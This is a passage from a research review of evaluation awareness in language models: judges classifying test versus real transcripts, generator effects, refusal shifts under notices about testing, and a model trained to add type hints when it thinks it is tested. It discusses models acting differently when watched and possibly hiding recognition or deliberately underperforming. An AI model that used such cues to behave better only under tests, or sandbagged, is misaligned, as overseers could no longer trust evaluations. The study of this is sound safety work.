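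Linear probes also depend on wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* finds that differences between models account for only a small share of the variation in probe scores. Averaging over several wordings can make a comparison of models reliable, but adding test items doesn't.

### A notice that the answer will be graded

Judges can also disagree about a single conspicuous sentence. In one task from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the user asks for a spreadsheet that models profit and loss, and the instructions include the notice "We will also grade your final message." Li and colleagues asked three judges whether this transcript came from a benchmark or from production.

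Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both called the task a benchmark and treated the notice that responses will be scored as decisive. Gemini explained that a client would not announce this. GPT-5.4 called the task practical. It noted the same sentence but gave more weight to the concrete business document the user wanted, and added that real work also has review criteria.

The three judges therefore cited the same cue but gave it different weight. Deleting the notice might change the verdicts of Opus and Gemini but not GPT-5.4's. That prediction is based on the judges' stated reasons, which are a poor guide to causes, and Li and colleagues did not report a version without the notice. The edit would be unusually easy because removing the notice doesn't change the spreadsheet task.

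Li and colleagues report that the judges disagree in this way on most GDPval transcripts. But GPT-5.4's verdict in this example was unusual for the question about origin, on which it labelled more than 89% of GDPval transcripts as evaluations on average. The wider disagreement probably comes from the question about motive, on which GPT-5.4's average for GDPval was at most 0.05.

### Which model wrote the replies

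Researchers who collect real conversations usually use whatever transcripts are available, from many models. Li and colleagues tested whether this mix of sources affects the verdicts. They had six models judge real coding sessions written by six models, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of judge and generator, and averaged the scores over two probe questions.

All six judges found the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Those sessions had an average P(eval) of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for sessions by the GPT models and 0.60 for those by the Gemini models. All of these transcripts are from deployment, so the ideal score would be zero.

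The researchers then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in P(eval) among its sources. A factor's share is the squared variation linked to that factor, divided by the total squared variation:

share = SS(factor) / SS(total)

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 27.08% |
| Generator | 11.25% |
| Particular pairings of judge and generator | 3.21% |
| Everything else, including differences between individual transcripts | 58.47% |

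A share of 11.25% can change a comparison between judges. Suppose a judge answers a single yes-or-no question and recognises 90% of tests. Its AUROC is 0.75 if it also mistakes 41% of real sessions for tests, as with the sessions by Opus 4.5, and 0.65 if it mistakes 60%, as with Gemini's. That difference is most of the gap between the best and worst of the 12 judges.

Li and colleagues say the generator's share should be zero in unbiased data. This would be true if users had been assigned to models at random, but programmers choose their own coding agents and bring their own projects. The generator's share may therefore include differences between users, kinds of project and the products in which the models ran.

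### Regenerating the last messages

OpenAI's replay method replaces the last reply in a real conversation with one from the new model. If the original model's style showed mainly in the latest messages, replacing the last reply would also remove the generator effect. Li and colleagues had each judge rewrite the last one, three, five or nine messages of about 30 conversations from each generator, then judge the results.

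| Messages regenerated | Generator's share of variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25% |
| 1 | 11.31% |
| 3 | 10.18% |
| 5 | 8.39% |
| 9 | 9.86% |

The effect hardly declined. Nine messages may still be a small part of a long coding session, and the earlier messages show what the original model did and how it wrote. The judges also could not access the users' files, so they wrote the new messages without calling tools.

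This doesn't undermine the main comparison by Williams and colleagues, because GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both groups. The problem arises when someone uses another company's conversations, as an outside researcher testing a Claude model on ChatGPT logs would have to.

Cue ablation usually avoids the problem too, because the original and the edited transcript share a generator. This no longer holds if a different language model makes the edit. In Devbunova's study, for example, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user messages as exam questions, which changed both the layout and the writer. A paraphrased control helps only if the model that made the edit also writes the control.

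### Style or choice of task

The generator effect could come from how the models write or from what their users ask for. To separate these, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. In one condition, they kept the original model's reply. In the other, each judge wrote its own reply to the same message and then judged the result, so only the user's message came from the original conversation.

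| Source of the user's request | P(eval) with the original reply | P(eval) with the judge's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.569 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.698 | 0.390 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.679 | 0.434 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.710 | 0.407 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.702 | 0.406 |

Opus 4.5's conversations looked the most like real use with the original replies, but the most like tests when the judges' replies replaced them. Something in Opus 4.5's original replies therefore more than made up for requests that seemed slightly artificial. Replacing the replies also reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 0.147 to 0.096, and the generator's share of the variance from 2.8% to 1.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the style of the replies is the main cause.

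The conclusion is reasonable for first replies, but first replies account for little of the original effect. With the original reply in place, the generator's share was 2.8%, about a quarter of the 11.25% found in whole sessions, and replacing the reply lowered that share by 1.8 percentage points. The rest of the effect must develop later in the session, where the models' tool-use habits, the products around them and the users' follow-up messages all differ. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

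The remaining spread of 0.096 also fits poorly with the researchers' statement that the tasks are roughly equivalent. Without the requests from Opus 4.5's users, the spread falls to 0.044. The experiment included only one Claude model, so we can't tell whether these are features of Claude's users and style in general or of one set of sessions.

The judges' own replies may also have affected the scores. Judges rated the replies of all six original models as more test-like than their own replacements, by 0.08 to 0.31. They may rate their own writing as more natural, or the replacements may have resembled ordinary chat because they were written without tools. In the larger experiment, judges rated transcripts from their own model family as only slightly less test-like than the others, with an average P(eval) of 0.498 compared with 0.521.

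### A correction for mixed sources

The simplest remedy, which Li and colleagues recommend where possible, is to use real conversations written by the judge's own model family. But a developer has no public conversations with a model before its release, and outsiders may never have enough. Li and colleagues therefore propose a statistical correction for mixed collections.

They group the deployment transcripts by generator family and by whether they are chats or agentic sessions. Suppose that a transcript has the score p, and that its group has an average m and a standard deviation s. The judge's own family has an average M and a standard deviation S. The correction first works out where the score would lie on the scale of the judge's own family,

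h = M + S × (p − m) / s

and then moves the score a tenth of the way towards it:

corrected score = 0.9p + 0.1h

For the six closed judges, this raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the AUROC obtained using only real conversations from the judge's own model family. The researchers treat this agreement as validation, but they acknowledge that the same-family figure is imperfect because it comes from a smaller and less varied set of transcripts.

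The arithmetic is a further reason for doubt. With five yes-or-no questions, P(eval) can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If a real transcript scores 1 in a group that averages 0.6, the judge's own family averages 0.4, and both standard deviations are 0.4, then h is 0.8 and the corrected score is 0.98. The transcript now ranks below every evaluation that scores 1, with which it was tied, but still above every evaluation that scores 0.8.

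The correction applies only to deployment scores and is nearly always too small to move a score past the next step on the scale, so it changes the AUROC almost entirely by breaking ties. If many deployment transcripts are tied with evaluations at the top of the scale, lowering their scores even slightly will raise the AUROC, whether or not the generator affected those scores. Researchers could check this by subtracting 0.001 from every deployment score. If the AUROC rose about as much as it did with the correction, the gain from the correction would not be evidence that the generator affected the scores.

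Li and colleagues compared the ranking of the six judges after correction with their ranking on conversations from their own families. The rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.89 with a 5% correction, then stayed level up to about 45%. Breaking ties would produce this pattern, because a very small correction breaks them as well as a larger one. With six judges and no tied ranks, 0.83 to 0.89 is also the smallest improvement possible. The researchers chose the 10% weight using the same six judges on which they validated it.

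The correction raised the scores for all six judges, including both Gemini models, and moved them closer to the own-family figures. The increase is puzzling too, because Gemini's sessions looked the most test-like on average. If the Gemini judges also rated them that way, restricting the real conversations to Gemini's own should have made them harder for those judges to tell from tests and lowered the AUROC. Other differences between the collections, such as the mix of chats and agentic sessions, may have outweighed the generator effect. Until someone tests the correction on new judges and new transcripts, the uncorrected scores are easier to interpret.

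### Which way this pushes AISI's result

Judges could barely tell AISI's staged everyday sessions from real ones. The generator effect could have affected this result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the staged ones it judged.

| Judge | Generator of the staged sessions | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | None, since both groups have the same generator |
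| Early Claude Opus 4.5 | Early Opus 4.5 | Lower, if Opus 4.5's work looks more real than Sonnet 4.5's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 | Unknown |
| A GPT or Gemini model (not tested) | The same GPT or Gemini model | Higher, if Sonnet 4.5's work looks as real as Opus 4.5's |

The early Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 62%. If it behaved like the judges in EvalDetectBench, the staged sessions may have looked real to it partly because Opus 4.5 had written them. The 62% would then be too low, and the scaffold less convincing than it seemed. A slight preference for its own writing would also lower its accuracy. But if Sonnet 4.5's sessions look just as real as Opus 4.5's, the 62% doesn't need correcting for this bias.

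The comparison is fairest for Sonnet 4.5, because it wrote both groups of transcripts. Only the early Opus 4.5 beat chance in the comparisons by Souly and colleagues, so Sonnet 4.5 must have scored below 50%. The generator effect cannot explain that result, which supports the claim that the scaffold was convincing to the models of the time.

The study used GPT-5 in other tests but not to judge these pairs. It would have been comparing its own staged work with real sessions by Claude, so high accuracy might have shown only that GPT-5's writing looks more like a test than Claude's does.

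Later judges have been much more accurate. In results Anthropic published with Opus 4.8, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 could tell real sessions from staged versions of the same tasks with 68% accuracy, while Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 each reached 79%. If the real sessions still come from an older model, part of this rise could reflect a growing difference between the old model's habits and the new one's. Using the same model for the real and staged sessions would show whether it does.

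### Priming with yes-or-no answers

Priming by the probe question leaves AUROC unchanged only when it raises every score by the same amount. AUROC falls if the question raises scores more for deployment transcripts than for evaluation transcripts, and rises if the reverse is true.

Even a uniform increase in suspicion can change the AUROC when the judge can only answer yes or no. Suppose that, with one question, a judge labels 80% of tests and 30% of real conversations as evaluations. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.30)/2 = 0.75. If a more leading question adds 2 to the log-odds of a "yes" for every transcript, the rates rise to about 97% and 76%, and the AUROC falls to 0.60.

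A question that a judge answers "yes" almost automatically can make the judge seem unaware, even though its ability has not changed. Most transcripts get the same answer, so many pairs are tied. This is another reason to choose questions separately for each judge. Asking several questions reduces the problem without eliminating it. Asking for a graded probability would preserve more of the judge's ranking of the transcripts, provided the judge uses the whole scale.

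The three indirect questions in EvalDetectBench don't mention evaluation, but they ask about something else, such as spontaneity or consequences, so they can't serve as an unprimed comparison. Li and colleagues consider the lack of such a comparison the best argument for also examining activations.

### Whether judges answer honestly

Asking the judge also assumes that its answers reflect what it has recognised. A model could hide this if its goals were better served by developers trusting their tests. If it answered "deployment" every time, or answered at random, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for a model that could not tell tests from deployment. Consistently wrong answers would be easier to detect because they would push the AUROC well below 0.5.

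When Anthropic applied a similar measure to Opus 4.8, the results depended on the kind of audit. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from 89 real internal coding sessions, but it had more trouble with audits that continued real sessions in a working sandbox. Anthropic found the second result encouraging but warned that a malicious model could easily produce it by deliberately underperforming.

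Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's 2026 Risk Report also raises the possibility that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The Risk Report describes current ways of measuring awareness as imperfect.

Researchers could test the honesty assumption by training a model to detect a particular feature of tests and to deny having noticed it, then checking whether the probe questions reveal that it did. They could start from Donnelly and colleagues' model, which uses a special sign to mark prompts it takes for evaluations. The experiment would not show whether ordinary models ever hide that they recognize an evaluation.

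### Newer models

None of the judges in EvalDetectBench is newer than March 2026. Figures for later models mostly count unprompted remarks about evaluation, so they are hard to compare with EvalDetectBench scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports fewer such remarks than for Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not explain the difference.

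Opus 5 may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less. The second happened with Opus 4.6, which made fewer spontaneous remarks about being tested than Opus 4.5 but recognised more tests when asked.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behavior on a safety test with their behavior in roughly similar situations from real coding sessions. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. If each mention counts as a judgment that the run is a test, each model's AUROC must lie between 0.67 and 0.90.

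That range overlaps with EvalDetectBench's 0.76 to 0.89, although nobody asked these models whether they were being evaluated. The two sets of figures come from different transcripts, and a single safety test may be easier to recognise than a mixture of 29 evaluations. But on some tests, models now volunteer much of what researchers previously had to ask for, and a question can't have primed those remarks.

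## Whether changing a cue changes behaviour as well as verdicts

Most cue studies measure a judge's verdict rather than a model's behaviour. A cue can have a large effect on one and little on the other, so a developer who fixes cues in order of their effect on a judge may start with the wrong ones.

### Two ways for a cue to change behaviour

Suppose a model takes a request for a test with probability p. It refuses a share r₁ of the requests that it takes for tests and a share r₂ of those that it takes for real. Then

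refusal rate = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂

A cue that raises p by some amount changes the refusal rate by that amount times (r₁ − r₂). No model refuses ordinary arithmetic, so both shares are zero there, and lettered options could raise p from 0.1 to 0.9 without causing any refusals. The cue also has no effect on refusals when a request is so dangerous that the model refuses it everywhere, because both shares are then one.

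A cue can also change behaviour without changing p. If a prompt includes a warning that unsafe answers count as failures, the model can infer which answer somebody wants, and it may comply even if it believes that the user is real.

Nayan and colleagues put different notes before 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 open-weight models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% without a note, 13.2% with a note saying that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with a note saying that the situation was real. Both notes lowered compliance, but they should have moved it in opposite directions if they worked only by changing what the models believed about testing. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious.

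In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model, the researchers described the same task as either real or hypothetical. Signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose from 1.7% with the real version to 3.9% with the hypothetical one, while outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. Models that were better at telling test transcripts from real ones changed their compliance less when a note reframed a harmful request (a rank correlation of −0.79). One would expect a positive correlation if better recognition led to larger changes in behaviour. But the notes state the context openly, so a model can react to them without being good at recognising tests, and the correlation may not hold for subtler cues.

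What a model thinks the test is for also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* reports 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety. These are correlations, and more dangerous prompts may cause both the mention of a test and the refusal. When the researchers inserted such mentions into the model's reasoning, the choice of mention shifted compliance by up to 21.9 percentage points. However, the paper contradicts itself about which kind raised compliance, so the experiment is better evidence that the wording affects compliance than of which wording raises it.

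### Notes about testing in six languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, a study from October 2026, measured behaviour directly. Researchers at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India used 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They tested Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M, a model developed for Indian languages. Each model answered every request five times, once preceded only by the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" and once with each of four notes added to that sentence.

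Another language model labelled the 47,880 answers without seeing the note and counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no real help or offered a safe alternative. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over models and languages.

| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, and unsafe responses count as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |
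| A machine-style tag that labels the session a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The AI safety team logs and reviews responses for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit notice raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. The smallest rises were for Gemma in Telugu and Kannada, where it already refused more than 91% of harmful requests without a notice, leaving little room for an increase. Measuring refusals alone would make the notice look like a weak cue in those cases, even if Gemma understood it clearly.

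Comparing the two notes about logging helps separate the effect of test framing from that of monitoring. Both state that someone records the responses, and neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation". The note with a safety review produced 4.6 points more refusals than the other (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7), so neither monitoring in general nor a reaction to the word "test" can explain the whole effect.

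It is less clear that the remaining difference comes from recognising a test. Companies also review real conversations for policy compliance, and a reminder of those policies is a reason to refuse in any setting. The explicit notice has a similar problem, because it specifies which answers count as failures. A useful control would be a note stating that the user is real and that unsafe answers break the rules. If refusals rose just as much, the models would be following the rules rather than reacting to a test. The researchers did not ask the models whether they thought they were being tested, and they switched off the reasoning that might have shown this.

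The results for harmless requests suggest that some of the effect is general caution. The explicit notice raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. Percentage points also exaggerate how selective the models were, because doubling the odds of refusal raises a rate of 80% to 89% but a rate of 5% only to about 10%. For Sarvam-M, the notice multiplied the odds by 2.35 on harmful requests and by 2.03 on harmless ones, so the effect was barely selective. Qwen2.5-72B was more selective, with factors of 2.69 and 1.46.

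Sarvam-M also differed in which note had the larger effect. It was the safety review, whereas on the other three models it was the machine-style tag.

A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, labelled 7,200 of the answers, and its labels matched the first judge's on 94% of them. On this subset, the explicit notice raised refusals by 16.2 points using the first judge's labels and 13.7 using the second's. The effect of quality logging was 2.9 points with the first judge's labels but only 0.7 with the second's, which is within chance. Native speakers mostly agreed with the first judge's labels, except in Telugu, where they rejected 21% of them.

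### The choice of baseline

The Indian study calls its baseline "deploy", but the baseline sentence doesn't mention deployment. This matters because telling a model that a request comes from a live interaction can change how often it refuses. In Burnat and Davidson's *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of requests presented as part of a safety evaluation, 55.0% of the same requests presented as a live interaction with a user, and 47.5% when they stood alone.

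The evaluation framing raised refusals by 11.8 points over the neutral version but by only 4.3 points over the live interaction, and the smaller difference could be chance with 20 requests. Telling the model that the user was real therefore produced most of the same increase. Nayan and colleagues' notes had the same pattern. If the models in the Indian study react similarly, the effect of test framing could be much smaller than 13.8 points when compared with an explicit statement of real use.

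### Prompts that carry an evaluation label

Most tests contain no explicit announcement that they are tests. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, compared such announcements with the cues that ordinary test prompts already contain. The study is a single-author draft that has not been peer reviewed. It covers 32,170 responses, with eight models in the early experiments and six in the later ones. Jonnalagadda's summary, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, gives much higher response counts for the later experiments than the draft does, and only the draft's counts are compatible with the total of 32,170.

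One experiment used 200 prompts from Needham and colleagues' collection, half labelled "evaluation" and half labelled "deployment". All six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points. The difference was significant for five of them after correction for multiple tests. Adding a notice about evaluation to the system prompt changed the overall refusal rate by at most 1.5 points in any model.

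The evaluation prompts may have given the tests away, as the summary's title suggests, but they also differ from the deployment prompts in how much they contain that a model might refuse. About 53 of the 100 evaluation prompts tested alignment, and the rest tested ability. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 refused none of the ability tests but refused 2%, 2% and 7% of the deployment prompts, so all their extra refusals came from the alignment tests. Recognition may have contributed to these refusals, but a collection with more harmful requests would produce the same gap in a model that did not recognise the tests.

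Jonnalagadda accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of recognition from the effects of subject matter, format or harmfulness, and describes the result as an association. A fairer comparison would match each harmful request from a test with an equally harmful one from a real user.

### A finding that did not replicate

Jonnalagadda also examined whether remarks about testing explain the changes in refusal. The system prompt included a notice that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the model's response and compare it with deployment behaviour. The notice raised the share of Qwen3-235B's reasoning that mentioned testing from 7% to 45%.

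The analysis divided safety prompts into those where Qwen3 mentioned testing only when it had the notice and those where it never mentioned testing. If mentioning testing led Qwen3 to refuse, the notice should have raised refusals more in the first group. It initially raised them by 22.2 points more, though with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 42.9. Jonnalagadda then preregistered a repeat with 200 new prompts, in which the difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. The draft treats the original finding as a false positive.

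The first result also depended on how the author classified remarks. It was not significant under an earlier choice of categories, but became significant after a check against 166 human labels led to a different choice.

The notice changed refusal rates even on prompts where the models never mentioned testing, so counting those mentions would not have detected the changes. In the repeat, the notice raised Qwen3's refusals on such prompts by 21.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate fell from 58.5% to 24.6% on 65 such prompts.

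The figure for Opus may be unreliable. Anthropic supplies only a summary of the model's reasoning, and 42.5% of the responses had no summary, so a remark is often missing because there is no reasoning text to read. A separate experiment gave Opus the same notice with 125 prompts from the same dataset and found no change in refusals. Jonnalagadda attributes the discrepancy to averaging over several kinds of task, but that finding comes only from safety prompts.

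Work on other models also casts doubt on whether remarks about evaluation cause changes in behaviour. Jonnalagadda describes a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted such remarks into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and found little effect on the answers. Responses in which the models made such remarks spontaneously differed from the others by at most 3.7 points.

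### Splitting a notice into three claims

The notice contains three claims, any of which could have affected refusals. In particular, the promise to compare the response with deployment behaviour may encourage a model to act as it would for an ordinary user. Jonnalagadda therefore tested each claim separately on alignment prompts, using 297 for Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 and 100 for each of the other four models.

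| System prompt | Opus 4.7 refuses | Opus 4.7 mentions testing | Qwen3 refuses | Qwen3 mentions testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29.0% | 3.0% | 25.6% | 1.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 27.3% | 2.7% | 25.9% | 22.9% |
| Safety researchers will review the response | 25.9% | 3.0% | 28.6% | 17.5% |
| Comparison with deployment behaviour | 25.9% | 4.0% | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| All three claims | 22.2% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 36.7% |

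The full notice lowered refusals by 6.7 points in Opus and raised them by 5.4 in Qwen3, and both changes were significant. The other four models showed no clear effect. No single claim had a significant effect on refusals in any model after correction.

Telling Qwen3 plainly that this was an evaluation increased mentions of testing by 21 points but refusals by only 0.3 points. This claim ranks first by its effect on mentions and last by its effect on refusals, though the ranking by refusals is unreliable because the differences between claims are small enough to be chance. Even so, a large effect on what the model wrote need not come with a comparable effect on what it did.

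The claims' separate effects add up to roughly the effect of the full notice. Jonnalagadda considers this most consistent with each claim contributing a share, but low statistical power would produce the same pattern. The confidence interval for the full notice in Opus is ±3.7 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. If each claim supplied a third of the effect, or 2.2 points, and was measured equally precisely, the study would have had only about a 5% chance of detecting any given claim's effect at the strictest corrected threshold. An 80% chance would have required about 2,900 prompts.

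If one claim had produced the whole effect, the chance of detecting it would have been about 75% in Opus and 40% in Qwen3. The result is therefore moderate evidence against a single decisive claim in Opus and weak evidence against one in Qwen3.

Jonnalagadda's experiment provides little evidence about how the claims combine. In Opus, the effect of the full notice differed from the sum of the separate claims' effects by 1.0 point, but the confidence interval ran from −4.7 to 7.1, so most of the 6.7-point drop could have come from the combination. Jonnalagadda did not test the claims in pairs, which would also have shown the effect of removing one claim from the full notice.

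The wording of the notices may explain why Opus refused less while every model in the Indian study refused more. The Indian notice states that unsafe responses count as failures. Jonnalagadda's notice doesn't say what a good response would be, and its mention of deployment behaviour could suggest a more relaxed standard. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so testing this explanation would require giving the same models both notices.

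### Reading recognition from an implanted habit

Refusals are a poor measure of whether a model recognises a test, because the harmfulness of the request, rules and general caution all affect them. Researchers can instead train a model to do something harmless only when it believes it is in a test, then count how often it does so. This avoids asking a question that might prime the model.

Tim Hua and colleagues built such models by further training Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B on invented documents. According to these documents, evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, while ordinary users prefer simpler code. Type hints are the optional annotations in the models that Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied. The Model Transparency Team at UK AISI used one of the models Hua and colleagues built to compare signs in its behaviour that it recognised evaluations with signs in its writing.

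The trained model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% when it announced deployment. The original model used them in 11–12% in both settings, so the extra type hints came from the training. When the trained model reasoned before answering, nearly all the extra type hints came with a written remark about evaluation. When instructed to answer at once, it still used type hints in about 25% of evaluations and 11% of deployment prompts, but made almost no remarks about evaluation.

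The team then took answers whose reasoning mentioned evaluation and resampled them up to 20 times, until the remark disappeared. About half of the new answers still contained type hints, so removing remarks about testing did not return this model to its behaviour in deployment. The remaining reasoning may have indirectly led the model to add type hints, for example through a thought about professional standards.

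A cue study could use the same habit in place of a judge. If h is the share of answers with type hints, a rough estimate of how often the model takes a prompt for a test is

(h − 0.12) / (0.70 − 0.12)

If removing a placeholder company name lowers h from 50% to 30%, the estimate falls from 66% to 31%. This assumes that the model shows the habit equally often whenever it recognises a test, and that the edit doesn't affect type hints in any other way. A rewrite that made a request less formal could break the second assumption, because formal requests may call for more careful code. Running the same edit on the original model would reveal such an effect.

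The first assumption is doubtful. UK AISI found that most other wordings of the announcements produced far fewer type hints and remarks, even though the wordings differed only slightly. The model may therefore have recognised a prompt as an evaluation even when it wrote no type hints.

UK AISI's experiment was also small, focused on one model and used prompts that state outright whether the model is being evaluated. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for subtle cues such as file names or a user's tone. The method requires access to a model's training, and the training may make the model more alert to evaluations than the version people use. The habit is also harmless by design, so it can show that a model recognised a test but not whether the model would have behaved worse without one.
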